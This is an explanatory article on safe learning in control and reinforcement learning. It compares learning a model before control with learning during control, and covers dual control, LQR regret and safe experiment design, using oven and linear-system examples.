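# Learning a model before control versus learning while controlling: the safety problem in reinforcement learning

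## Models, control and the two orders of learning

Control engineering is the study of how to choose the inputs of a machine or process so that it behaves as its operators want. For example, a thermostat switches a boiler on and off, and an autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces. Choosing inputs well requires some knowledge of how the machine responds, but this knowledge is often incomplete. A robot's designers may not know how the weight is distributed inside a parcel it carries. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its actions by trying them and recording a numerical reward, has the same problem and usually starts with less knowledge. In both fields the missing knowledge has to come from data, and designers have to decide whether to gather it before the machine starts its work or during it.

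Whether to learn a model before controlling a machine or while controlling it matters most when some of the machine's states are dangerous. *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) observes that many methods learn the unknown model before the control phase, although the aim is to keep the system inside a safe region. This is a problem because engineers know least about the machine while they are experimenting on it, and a safety guarantee that depends on the finished model cannot cover the experiments that produced it. The paper proposes learning and controlling at the same time, with safety limits that start tight and loosen as measurements come in. Whether the change of order itself makes such a method safe is a separate question.

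### An oven and its equation

Take an electric oven with a power dial and a thermometer. The oven is the *plant*, the engineers' word for the physical or simulated system under control. Let x(t) be its temperature at minute t, in degrees above the room, and u(t) the power during that minute, in kilowatts. A fair description of one minute is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

Here a is the fraction of the warmth that remains after a minute, b is the number of degrees that one kilowatt adds, and w(t) is whatever the other two terms leave out, such as a draught or an opened door. Engineers call x the state, u the input and w the disturbance. The whole rule is a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the present state and the input. With a = 0.95 and b = 10, an oven at 100 degrees that receives one kilowatt will be at 105 degrees a minute later. A *controller*, which reinforcement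 learning researchers call a "policy", is the rule that picks u(t) from the readings so far.

*System identification* means fitting a and b to recorded inputs and temperatures. One can easily find a by switching the oven off and watching it cool, but finding b requires heating. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) likewise notes that in linear systems generally, nobody can study the input's effect without using the input.

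The input also has to vary. Under constant power and without disturbances, the oven settles at b u/(1 − a), which is 200 degrees for one kilowatt. A model with a = 0.9 and b = 20 gives the same temperature, so readings from the settled oven cannot distinguish the two models. Readings taken while the dial is turned up and down can. This variation is called *excitation*, and it is *persistent* if it never dies out. Ordinary operation tends to supply little of it, because most controllers are meant to keep the system steady.

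### Learning first, or learning on the job

In the learn-first approach, also called identify-then-control, engineers run an experiment, fit a model, design a controller from it and only then put the machine to work. Finding an adequate model usually takes more than one attempt. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture material on system identification shows the process as a loop in which engineers revise the experiment, the class of models or the measure of fit when a model fails validation. Once a model passes, it stays fixed.

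In the simultaneous approach, the oven bakes while the estimates are still changing. The simplest version refits a and b after every reading and recomputes the power from the new values. Other versions skip the model and adjust the controller directly.

Many methods fall between learning a model first and learning while controlling. Farokhi and colleagues describe work that learns in batches and redesigns the controller after each batch. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) counts updates between trials as offline learning and updates during a trial as online learning. A batch method keeps its model fixed within each batch, so it seems to have the same risks as learning the model first, on a smaller scale.

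### Limits and model errors

Suppose the oven's lining tolerates at most 200 degrees above room temperature. This is a *safety constraint*, meaning a limit on states or inputs. A *hard constraint* must hold at every step. A *chance constraint* must hold with a stated probability, and it matters whether that probability applies to each step or to the whole run. If a limit holds with probability 0.99 at each step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in a hundred steps is 0.63. Brunke and colleagues add a weaker level, where they place many reinforcement learning methods. At this level, the designer penalizes violations and hopes that the controller learns to avoid them.

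Suppose someone wants the oven at 180 degrees, and the fitted values are a = 0.95 and b = 10. *Certainty equivalence* means designing as if the estimates were exactly right, which here gives a constant dial setting of 0.9 kilowatts. If b is really 12, the oven goes to 216 degrees and the lining fails.

The alternative begins with an *uncertainty set*, which contains every model still compatible with prior knowledge and the data so far. Say that a is certain, that b lies between 8 and 12, and that the disturbance never exceeds one degree a minute. *Robust control* looks for one controller that works for every model in the set. The highest safe constant power is then 0.75 kilowatts, because (12 × 0.75 + 1)/0.05 = 200. If b is in fact 10 and the air is still, the oven reaches only 150 degrees, and the missing 30 are the price of the protection. If better data narrow b to between 9.8 and 10.2,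 the safe power rises to 0.88 kilowatts and the temperature to about 176. (A controller that reads the thermometer while it heats would do better than any fixed setting. The fixed setting just keeps the arithmetic short.)

*Model predictive control*, or MPC, uses the model to plan a short sequence of inputs, say ten minutes of power settings, applies the first one and plans again from the next reading. Limits can be included in the planning problem, but the problem may stop having a solution. For example, a car travelling fast towards a wall ten metres away has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Recursive feasibility* rules this out by ensuring that a safe action now leaves a safe action available at every later step. It matters when judging any guarantee. The one that Farokhi and colleagues prove, for instance, holds provided that their optimisation problem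 has a solution at the step in question.

*Regret* is the total performance lost compared with a controller that knew a and b from the start, including losses from cold cakes and wasted electricity. Unless the designer penalizes overheating, a controller can damage the lining once, early on, and still have low regret.

### What learning first can get wrong

The experiment may itself be dangerous. Large swings in power make it easier to estimate b despite the disturbances, but the largest swings also bring the oven closest to its limit, before there is a reliable model to predict how close. Engineers have long weighed the benefits of identification against the disruption it causes. In *Iterative Model Improvement*, Forgione (2013) describes two standard formulations. One fixes the largest tolerable perturbation and looks for the excitation that gives the best controller, while the other fixes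 the required performance and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. He lists the division into two distinct phases, identification and normal operation, among the limitations of this work. Limiting the perturbation also does not guarantee that the temperature stays below 200 degrees, since the response depends on a and b, which the experiment is meant to find.

Even a careful experiment can collect data under the wrong conditions. An oven loses heat faster when it is very hot, so a value of *a* fitted at 60 degrees will be too high at 200. This error is on the safe side, because the model predicts a higher temperature than the oven will reach. A braking model fitted on dry road is dangerous on ice because it underestimates the stopping distance. Ljung (2013), in *System Identification Overview*, advises concentrating the power of the input at the frequencies where a good fit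 is essential. This advice is sound but circular, because the best experiment generally depends on properties of the plant that the experiment is meant to identify.

A controller can also rely on errors in its model, as in the 216-degree case. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, describes how identification research has moved to address this problem over some fifteen years, shifting from fitting a single nominal model for the controller to designing uncertainty sets for it. This solves much of the problem without changing the order of learning and control.

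Robust design gives no protection once the plant has changed so much that it falls outside the uncertainty set. Door seals wear out and heating elements age, so a set that contained the true b last year may not contain it now, and no one will notice unless someone is still comparing predictions with readings. This seems to be the clearest argument for continuing to learn. Feldbaum (1962), in *On optimal control of Markov processes*, studied plants whose characteristics change at random and found that the optimal controller both stores new information and lets obsolete information decay.

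### Dual control

The idea behind that controller was two years old. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), Feldbaum had introduced the term *dual control* for a problem that every system has when it learns while controlling. Each input both steers the plant and reveals something about it, but the best input for steering is often a poor one for learning.

*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) illustrates the second purpose with a plant whose output is the input multiplied by an unknown number θ, plus random noise of variance 1. If P is the variance of the current estimate of θ, an input u changes it to P/(1 + P u²). Starting from P = 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance at 1, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. Someone who would prefer a gentle input therefore has to use a larger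 one to learn more about θ.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, calculated how much probing can reduce the cost of control. Their plant follows the oven's equation with a constant push of 3.5 added at every step. The controller has two steps in which to keep the state near zero, with a small penalty for using the input. In one of their cases the estimate of b is zero with a variance of 0.5, so b is as likely to be negative as positive. A certainty-equivalence controller acts as if b were exactly zero. An input would then have no effect but still be penalized, so the controller applies none and learns nothing that would help at the second step. The average cost is 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse averaged 10,000 simulated runs for each candidate first input and found that the best, 1.67, reduces the cost to 17.60. On average this input makes the first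 step slightly worse, but it lowers the total cost because it shows the sign of b before the second step.

Uncertainty can also favor a smaller input. When the estimate of b in the same plant is −0.5 and the variance is unchanged, certainty equivalence applies an input of 5.30 at a cost of 17.18, while the best first input is 2.46 at a cost of 12.50. A larger input amplifies the uncertainty in b, so the result varies more. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this effect *caution* and the opposite effect *probing*.

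Caution alone can lead to a self-reinforcing failure that engineers call turn-off. A cautious controller acts weakly because b is uncertain. The weak action yields little information about b, so the uncertainty grows and the next action is weaker still. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of Danish lecture slides, describes the effect and concludes that cautious controllers suit plants with nearly constant parameters but are generally unsuitable for time-varying ones. Learning while controlling had seemed most attractive for time-varying plants.

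*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) distinguishes adaptive control, which considers only past observations, from dual control, which also considers future ones. Refitting the model after each reading is therefore not enough by itself for dual control. Reinforcement learning researchers call the conflict between learning and control the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

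In principle, one can solve the problem exactly by working backwards from the last step and computing the best input for every combination of plant state and state of knowledge about the plant. In the model with the single unknown θ, the state of knowledge consists of two numbers, the estimate and its variance. Wang and colleagues note that even in this case the calculation generally yields no closed formula. With ten unknown parameters, the estimates, variances and covariances come to 65 numbers, and a table that allowed each of them ten values would have 10^65 entries.

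Engineers therefore use approximations. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) reports that many approximations start with a cautious controller and add a term to its objective that rewards better parameter estimates. Others replace the whole problem with an easier one, but *Tractable Dual Optimal Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Sehr and Bitmead, 2017) points out that the usual replacements lose the optimal probing.

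Some special cases do have explicit solutions. Rantzer derives a dual controller for linear systems with a single input, where everything is known except the effect of that input, which lies within given bounds. The controller adds a random component to the input until the data are sufficient, then switches to plain certainty equivalence. Rantzer proves a bound on the overall size of states and inputs relative to the disturbances. But neither his problem nor the examples of Bar-Shalom and Tse and of Wang and colleagues set a limit that the state must never cross, so an optimal probe in any of them could take an oven past 200 degrees.

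### Order is one thing, protection another

Learning while controlling a system is not automatically safe. Brunke and colleagues write that reinforcement learning typically starts with random actions and that exploratory actions may be unsafe. Farokhi and colleagues add that, without a model, safety can often be guaranteed only after a sufficiently long period of learning, not during it. A separate experiment can also be made safe by allowing only test inputs that are safe for every model in the uncertainty set.

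*Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) describes a controller that learns safely while it operates. For linear systems with bounded disturbances, it narrows the uncertainty set while robustly keeping states and inputs within their limits throughout. It also accounts for the expected narrowing when it chooses inputs, so it probes the system deliberately.

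| | Data collection unprotected | Data collection protected |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning and control separate** | Test the oven at full power, fit a and b, then design and operate | Test only with pulses that are safe for every model in the uncertainty set, then fit, design and operate |
| **Learning and control simultaneous** | Start from random actions on the real machine and improve by trial and error | Narrow the uncertainty set during operation while respecting the limits for every model left in it, as Parsi and colleagues do |

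The table leaves out whether the final controller allows for errors in the model, because controllers in every cell may or may not do so. An engineer can run a carefully protected experiment and then design by certainty equivalence, or run a reckless one and design a robust controller from the results.

Both protected cells need knowledge from outside the data. Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can only follow from the assumptions built into the problem. Before the first pulse of heat, the engineer needs an upper bound on b. If the manufacturer guarantees that b is below 20, and the disturbance stays within one degree, then one minute at two kilowatts warms a cold oven by at most 41 degrees and the test can go ahead. But if b is actually 150, the same minute takes the oven to about 300 degrees.

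## A linear system without safety limits: what identifying first costs

The oven has one state and one input. Larger linear plants obey the same equation, with lists of numbers in place of single ones:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) contains n states, u(t) contains p inputs, and A and B are matrices (tables of coefficients) with n(n + p) entries in total. The *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is the problem of keeping such a plant near zero at the lowest average cost per step in the long run. The cost of each step is quadratic in the state and the input. With one state and one input, it is q x² + r u², where the designer chooses the weights q and r. No state is forbidden. An oven 200 degrees from its target has 10,000 times the state cost of one 2 degrees away, but the problem does not model damage such as a failed lining.

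A designer who knows A and B can use a standard formula to calculate the best controller, u(t) = K x(t), where the gain K is fixed. For example, if a = 1.2, b = 1, q = r = 1 and the random disturbances have variance 1, any deviation grows by a fifth at each step without control. The best gain, −0.79, leaves 1.2 − 0.79 = 0.41 of a deviation after one step and gives an average cost of 1.95. A designer who has to find a and b first will do worse, and for LQR it is possible to calculate by how much.

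### Testing from a fresh start

In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) analysed an identify-then-control scheme for this problem. Each experiment resets the state to zero, then runs the plant for a few steps on white noise, a fresh random input at every step. They then use least squares to choose the A and B whose one-step predictions have the smallest total squared error. Finally, they design a robust controller for all plants within an estimated distance of the fitted one.

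That distance has a theoretical bound. After N experiments, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in B is at most

16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ)/N)

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the disturbance and the input. Four times as many experiments halve this bound, and so does doubling the size of the input. The bound for A has a similar form, but it also shrinks when the plant amplifies inputs and disturbances, because larger movements stand out better from the noise. Dean and colleagues point out an odd consequence: heavily damped plants are easy to control and hard to estimate, while unstable plants are the reverse.

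The square root in this formula is more useful than the constant. For three states, three inputs, equal noise levels and 95% confidence, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 1.5 million experiments. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that such constants often don't match practice, and they recommend the *bootstrap* for everyday use. One simulates the same experiments many times on the fitted model, refits A and B each time and records how far the new estimates are from the original ones. In their simulations, this gave error estimates about twice the true errors, which is cautious but usable, although the method lacks the formula's theoretical guarantee.

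They tested the whole scheme on a simulated plant with three weakly coupled states, each with its own input. Without control, an isolated state would grow by 1% per step. The cost function weighted the input a thousand times as heavily as the state. They repeated the identification 100 times. With data from 60 six-step experiments, the certainty-equivalence controller stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions.

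A small estimation error can cause such a failure. For one of the three states alone, with a = 1.01 and b = 1, the best gain is only −0.042 because the objective penalizes inputs heavily. This gain reduces a deviation to 0.968 of its size at each step. If the fit gives a = 0.95, an error of 6%, the model predicts that the plant will settle without control, so the calculated gain shrinks to −0.009. The real plant then multiplies each deviation by 1.001 at every step and slowly drifts away.

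The certainty-equivalence calculation doesn't show whether the controller might fail to stabilise the plant, although the engineer can check stability separately. The robust calculation has no solution when the uncertainty is too large, so the engineer learns of the problem before switching the controller on. However, when the certainty-equivalence controller did stabilise the plant, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers.

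### Ignoring small errors

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) explained that last observation in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. Let ε be a bound on the errors in A and B. Dean and colleagues had proved that the excess cost of their robust controller is at most proportional to ε. Mania, Tu and Recht proved that the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most proportional to ε² when ε is small enough.

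The reason is that a small error in the model shifts the gain proportionally, but near the best gain the cost rises only with the square of that shift. In the plant with a = 1.2, suppose the engineer knows a exactly but takes b to be 1.1 when it is really 1. The calculated gain becomes −0.75 and the average cost rises by 0.007. If the engineer takes b to be 1.2, the gain becomes −0.71 and the cost rises by 0.026, nearly four times as much for twice the error.

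The model error generally falls as 1/√N, so the excess cost of certainty equivalence falls as 1/N, whereas the proven rate for the robust design is 1/√N. But Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence is guaranteed to stabilise the plant only when ε is much smaller than the robust design requires, and they conclude that robustness matters when the uncertainty is moderate. The constants in their proof are also far from practical values. One factor is the fifteenth power of a number that measures the size of the plant and its best controller. For the plant with a = 1.2, this factor is about 11 million, while the actual excess cost in the example is roughly 0.7 ε².

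A compromise seems to work better than either extreme. Dean and colleagues also tried a controller that minimises the cost of the fitted model, subject only to the condition that it stabilises every plant within the error bounds. It performed nearly ten times better than their fully robust design. Mania and colleagues explain that once the errors are small, the condition has no effect and the method reduces to certainty equivalence. The design therefore gives protection while the model is poor without sacrificing performance once the model is good.

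### How long to test

Dean and colleagues count experiments but attach no cost to them. If the plant is already supposed to be working, the test phase counts towards regret. Suppose that each test step costs c more than a step under the best controller, and that the controller designed after N test steps loses C/N per step. Over T steps in total, with N much smaller than T, the regret is about

cN + CT/N

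Longer tests raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at N = √(CT/c), and the regret is then 2√(cCT). With c = 1, C = 100 and T = 10,000, the best test lasts 1,000 steps. It costs 1,000, the later losses come to another 1,000, and the total is 2,000. (The operating phase really lasts T − N steps. Counting it exactly lowers the total to 1,900 and leaves the best N unchanged.)

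The regret therefore grows as the square root of T. Running the same plant for 40,000 steps doubles the regret to 4,000 but halves the average loss per step from 0.2 to 0.1. The regret is also not very sensitive to N. Testing for 500 or 2,000 steps in the original case gives a regret of 2,500, so an engineer who misjudges C by a factor of four increases the regret by only a quarter.

The square-root law depends on the cost function being flat at its minimum. If the loss after the test were proportional to the model error itself, it would be D/√N per step for some constant D, and the total would be cN + DT/√N. The best N would then be (DT/2c)^(2/3), and the regret would grow as T^(2/3). Operating eight times as long would multiply the regret by 4, compared with about 2.8 under the square-root law.

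### Learning on the job does not improve the rate

A simultaneous learner can follow a certainty-equivalence controller, add a little random noise with variance s to every input, and refit the model from time to time. In reinforcement learning this is called *ε-greedy exploration*. Mania and colleagues sketch the trade-off in choosing s, given here without constants. The noise adds about sT to the regret over the whole run. The squared model error falls to about 1/(sT), so the imperfect controller adds about 1/s in total. The sum of the two is smallest at s = 1/√T, so the regret again grows as √T.

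This is the same calculation as for the separate test, with sT in place of N. At least in this rough form, the rate depends on the total amount of excitation, not on whether the plant receives it in one block at the start or in small doses throughout. The same two exponents also appear in the history of the simultaneous approach. Dean and colleagues obtained T^(2/3) in 2018 by combining added noise with their robust controller, and later work reduced this to √T using certainty equivalence. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) traces the underlying idea to the 1980s, when Chen and Guo showed that the cost can converge to its optimum if the exploration fades at a suitable rate.

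Researchers had hoped for much lower regret, because in many simpler learning problems with costs of this shape it grows only as the logarithm of T. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret for LQR in general. For any algorithm and almost any plant, there is a nearby plant on which the regret is at least of order √(p² n T). They also proved that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the plant.

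Their lower bound relies on the fact that good control produces uninformative data. Suppose a controller applies u = −0.8x to the plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1. The next state is then 0.4x plus the disturbance. A plant with a = 1.6 and b = 1.5 would respond in exactly the same way, because 1.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 is also 0.4. No amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two plants, although their best gains are different (−0.79 and −0.87). The settled oven had the same problem, although here the state never stops moving. To tell the plants apart, the learner has to depart from u = −0.8x, and every departure makes control worse.

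There are exceptions when ordinary operation reveals enough about the system, for example because the designer already knows part of the dynamics. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) adds problems in which the objective does not penalize some inputs. In these problems, certainty equivalence can achieve regret that grows only as a power of log T, even though optimal control does not fully reveal the dynamics.

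So in the standard problem, separating learning from control need not worsen the rate. But the calculation for the separate test depends on several assumptions, some of which are easier to drop than others.

The engineer has to know T to choose N, but this is a minor obstacle. They can plan for 1,000 steps, then another 2,000, then 4,000, with a new test in each block, and the regret grows by a constant factor of at most about 3.4. The result is a batch method, and Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm is fairly similar, since it refits its model in periods that double in length.

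The plant must also stay the same for all T steps. If it drifts, as an ageing oven does, the loss after the test does not remain at C/N.

More seriously, the model has to be good enough after N steps for the controller to stabilise the plant. The term C/N covers only small model errors, not a controller that fails to do this. If a bad fit makes each deviation grow by 20% per step, the squared deviation grows by a factor of about 7 × 10^15 in a hundred steps. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a fit would outweigh everything else in the average regret. A simultaneous learner can refit when the state starts to diverge, whereas a strict learn-first scheme never checks for this. In practice an operator would presumably shut the plant down and test again.

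Finally, the cost per step during the test phase must not grow with the length of the test. For an unstable plant, it does grow unless something keeps the state near zero.

### What the rate hides

Take the plant with a = 1.2 once more and leave it without any control:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + w(t)

The disturbance has variance 1 and the state starts at zero. After k steps the variance of the state is 1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44^(k−1), which equals (1.44^k − 1)/0.44. The standard deviation is about 9 after 10 steps, 58 after 20 steps and 2,200 after 40 steps. Under the best controller, the standard deviation would stay at 1.1. An uninterrupted test of 1,000 steps, the length of the ideal test in the calculation above, would raise it to around 10^79.

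These large deviations make the unstable plant's coefficient, a, easier to estimate. By a rough calculation, the error in the estimate after 20 uncontrolled steps is between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with about 0.2 for a plant with a = 0.5. LQR only penalizes large deviations, but if the plant had a safety limit at 20, the most informative part of the experiment would lie beyond it.

Dean and colleagues solve this problem with restarts. After six uncontrolled steps the standard deviation is only 4.2, and then the state returns to zero. They note that being able to reset is important in practice for potentially unstable systems. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but an aircraft in flight cannot return to its initial state every few seconds.

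Without restarts, the engineer needs a preliminary controller that keeps the plant stable during the test. Applying u = −0.8x plus noise of variance 1 holds the standard deviation of x at about 1.5 throughout the test. With b = 1, any gain between −2.2 and −0.2 stabilises the plant, so the preliminary gain does not have to be accurate, but the engineer must have one before the test starts. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm takes a stabilising controller as an input and also has a burn-in period before it relies on its own designs. Learning while controlling therefore requires the same prior knowledge as a safe separate test.

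A bound on regret also allows a single large deviation, as with the oven's lining. A regret of 2,000 could come from 1,000 steps that each add 2, or from one excursion to about 45.

### Plants that are hard to learn in either order

The preliminary gain must at least have the right sign. If the engineer believes b is −1 when it is 1, the calculated gain is +0.79 and the state nearly doubles at every step. With one state and one input, a few tests are enough to determine the sign. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) constructs plants in which finding the sign takes an enormous amount of data.

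The example is a chain of n states with one input at the far end. The input and each later link pass on only a fraction μ of what they receive. At each step, the state at the near end adds the signal from the chain and a random disturbance to its old value, so it drifts unless the controller corrects it. The final link is either +μ or −μ, and the engineer does not know which. A controller designed for the wrong sign cannot stabilise the plant. With μ = 1/2 and ten states, an input reaches the near end at about a thousandth of its original size, and its effect must be distinguished from disturbances with a standard deviation of 1.

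Tsiamis and colleagues proved a lower bound on the data that any method needs for the worst plant of this general kind. With μ = 1/2, inputs of average squared size 1 and a failure probability of at most 5%, the bound is about 240 samples for five states, 250,000 for ten and 260 billion for twenty. Each extra state multiplies it by four. The bound holds however the test inputs are chosen, even if they are adapted as the data come in.

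Plants that respond too strongly can be just as difficult. In a chain of integrators, each state adds up the values of the one before it, so small disturbances accumulate into very large ones, and any exploratory input adds a great deal of regret. Tsiamis and colleagues showed that for plants like these, the regret of every algorithm still grows as √T, but multiplied by a factor that is exponential in the length of the chain. By their formula, this factor is at least 55 for 22 states and at least 40,000 for 42. Earlier results had described the difficulty as polynomial in the number of states, which was correct only if certain properties of the plant were treated as constants, and those properties can themselves grow exponentially.

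These are worst cases with particular structures. The stabilisation example relies on a disturbance that enters only at the near end of the chain, and Tsiamis and colleagues leave open whether equally hard cases exist when noise excites every state. The difficulty depends on the *controllability index*, which for a chain is the number of steps an input needs to reach every state. If this index grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, and the links are not too weak, the amount of data needed stays polynomial. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) had already found that the same index matters for identification alone. A system that is hard to identify is not necessarily hard to learn to control, because a controller may not need the whole model, but in the chain it needs the sign that is hard to find.

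The stabilisation bound applies to the number of samples multiplied by the average squared input, so an engineer who uses inputs ten times larger may need only a hundredth of the data. LQR discourages such inputs only through its cost function, whereas limits on a plant's states and inputs may rule them out.

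## A linear system with safety limits: designing experiments that stay inside them

In this example, the state of the earlier plant (a = 1.2, b = 1) must stay between −5 and 5. The preliminary controller, u = −0.8x plus random noise of variance 1, keeps the state's standard deviation at about 1.5. If the noise and the disturbances are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), the state is outside its limits about 0.12% of the time, or about once per 1,000-step test on average. The noise added for the experiment causes nearly all of these violations, since without it the same controller would break the limits only about once in 200 such tests.

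Weaker noise makes violations rarer, but Gaussian noise has no largest value, so some risk always remains. Guaranteeing a hard constraint requires bounded noise and disturbances. If neither exceeds 1, the state in this example cannot exceed (1 + 1)/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 3.3, and the test is safe. But the 0.4 depends on a and b, which are still unknown.

### Bounded noise on top of a safe controller

A rough idea of a and b is enough to design experiments that stay within the limits. *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2019) studies the *constrained LQR*, which has the same cost as ordinary LQR but requires the state and the input to stay within fixed limits at every step, for every sequence of disturbances up to a known size. The engineer starts with coarse estimates of A and B and known bounds on their errors, and uses these to design a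 robust controller. The engineer then adds bounded random noise to the controller's inputs, records one continuous run, fits a better model to the data by least squares, and designs the final controller from that model.

Dean and colleagues write that without the initial knowledge, no safety guarantee would be possible. If a and b could be any numbers, a state of 0.01 might become 10 in a single step, and no input would reliably fix this.

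Suppose instead that the engineer knows that a is between 1.1 and 1.3, that b is between 0.9 and 1.1 and that disturbances never exceed 1. The input is u = −1.2x + η, where the noise η never exceeds h. The next state is then

x(t+1) = (a − 1.2b) x(t) + b η(t) + w(t)

For every allowed pair of a and b, the factor a − 1.2b lies between −0.22 and 0.22. The noise acts as an additional disturbance, and because b is unknown, the calculation uses its largest possible value, 1.1. A state that starts at zero therefore never exceeds (1 + 1.1h)/(1 − 0.22), which stays within the limit of 5 as long as h is at most 2.6.

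If the test determines a and b to within 0.01, the safe noise level rises to about 3.9. A tighter limit on the state lowers it. If the state had to stay within 1.2 instead of 5, even h = 0 would be unsafe, because disturbances alone could push the state to 1.28 on some of the plants that are still possible. No other fixed gain has a better worst case.

### How to find the controller

Searching directly for a safe gain K is difficult when the system has several states. Each step multiplies the effect of a past disturbance by the matrix A + BK, so the state depends on high powers of K, and simple limits on the state become complicated conditions on K. Dean and colleagues avoid this with *system level synthesis*, which means first choosing how the controlled plant should respond to a disturbance and then working out the controller that produces this response.

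For one state, let Φx(t) be the fraction of a disturbance that is still present in the state t steps later, and let Φu(t) be the input that the controller applies in reaction, per unit of disturbance. The two are linked by the plant's equation:

Φx(1) = 1,  Φx(t+1) = a Φx(t) + b Φu(t)

If no disturbance exceeds W, a state that starts at zero never exceeds W times the sum of the absolute values of Φx(1), Φx(2) and so on. The limits on the state and input therefore become simple conditions on the responses. Finding the responses that minimise the control objective under these conditions is a *convex program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. To keep the problem finite, Dean and colleagues optimise only the first few responses and bound the rest.

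Errors in the model act like larger disturbances. In the example above, the gain of −1.2 would remove a disturbance after one step if a were exactly 1.2 and b exactly 1. Because the estimates may be wrong, disturbances can have the same effect as ones 1/(1 − 0.22) = 1.28 times as large on a perfectly known plant. The full method uses a similar calculation to tighten every limit.

If the convex program has a solution, the resulting controller keeps the system inside its limits at all times, for every plant within the error bounds. Dean and colleagues therefore describe feasibility as a certificate of safety. The engineer obtains this certificate before applying the first input, and the controller then stays fixed, so there is no later optimisation problem to solve. If the program has no solution, some other controller may still be able to keep the plant safe, because the program relies on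 cautious bounds.

### The test on a double integrator

Dean and colleagues tried the method on a simulated plant with two states, analogous to the position and speed of a cart. At each step the position changes by a tenth of the speed, and the input changes the speed. Both states had to stay between −8 and 8 and the input between −4 and 4, with disturbances of up to 0.1. The initial estimates of A and B each had an error of 0.1. These estimates were accurate enough to find controllers that respected the limits while adding noise of up to 0.5 to the input, five times the largest disturbance.

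The estimation errors fell over the course of the runs. With errors of only 0.001 and no added noise, the controller could start from states closer to the limits. In theory they fall at the same square-root rate as without limits. (The proof assumes for simplicity that the noise is no larger than the disturbance, so it does not strictly cover this example.)

The cost of the final controller depends on how close the ideal controller comes to the limits. A controller based on an imperfect model has to keep some distance from them. If the ideal controller would have kept that distance anyway, the extra caution does not raise the cost, but if the ideal controller operates right at a limit, any model error does. In the example, the result changed abruptly with the size of the errors. The conditions for the performance guarantee did not hold with errors of 0.05 or more, while with errors of 0.03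 or less the extra caution added almost nothing to the cost. The initial model, with errors of 0.1, was therefore good enough for a safe experiment but not for a guarantee about cost.

This is a learn-first method that keeps the plant within its safety limits during learning. A controller runs throughout the experiment but is not redesigned until the end. Even if the first hundred measurements show that much stronger noise would be safe, the experiment continues at its original noise level.

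### Safe starting points, one step at a time

Some experiments can continue only by using their early results. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) studied plants in which the engineer chooses only the starting point. The plant either has no input or already has a fixed controller, so its equation is x(t+1) = A x(t) with an unknown matrix A. The engineer begins with a set of possible matrices and picks a starting point from which every matrix in the set would keep the state inside the safe region. After observing a short run, the engineer discards the matrices that do not fit it and picks the next starting point. As the set of matrices shrinks, the set of safe starting points can only grow.

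With one state and no disturbances, a single step is enough to learn the system. Suppose each state is *a* times the previous one, *a* is somewhere between −2 and 2, and the safe region is −1 to 1. Any start between −0.5 and 0.5 is safe for the next step. If the system moves from 0.5 to 0.6, then *a* is 1.2, and the engineer can now start as far out as 0.83 and still be safe for the next step.

Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with two states, p and q, in which the order of the experiments matters:

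p(t+1) = c p(t) + d q(t)
q(t+1) = e p(t) + f q(t)

The engineer knows that c and f are between 1 and 2 and that d and e are between 0 and 1. Both states must stay between 1 and 3. In the worst case, the next p is 2p + q, which already equals 3 when p and q are both 1, so the only safe starting point is (1, 1).

Suppose the plant moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). Then c + d = 1, which is possible only if c = 1 and d = 0. The second equation gives e + f = 2, which leaves e unknown. Repeating the experiment would give the same result, so an engineer who had to choose every starting point in advance could never find e.

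But after the first result, the engineer knows that other starting points are safe. From (2, 1), the next p must be 2, and the next q is 2e + (2 − e) = 2 + e, which lies between 2 and 3 whatever e is. The plant moves to (2, 3), so e = 1 and f = 1, and the engineer now knows the whole matrix.

Ahmadi and colleagues proved that this works in general. Their algorithm finds each safe starting point by solving linear programs, which are convex programs with only linear conditions. For a plant with n states, it either finds A after at most n measurements or shows that safe learning is impossible. When starting points differ in cost, using earlier results to choose later ones also lowers the cost. In 100 random examples with four states, the cost averaged −1.22 with this approach, compared with −0.77 when the engineer fixed all the starting points in advance.

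The guarantee that n measurements are enough assumes no disturbances or measurement errors. If both are present but bounded, the method can still find safe starting points, but a measurement no longer determines the plant's response exactly.

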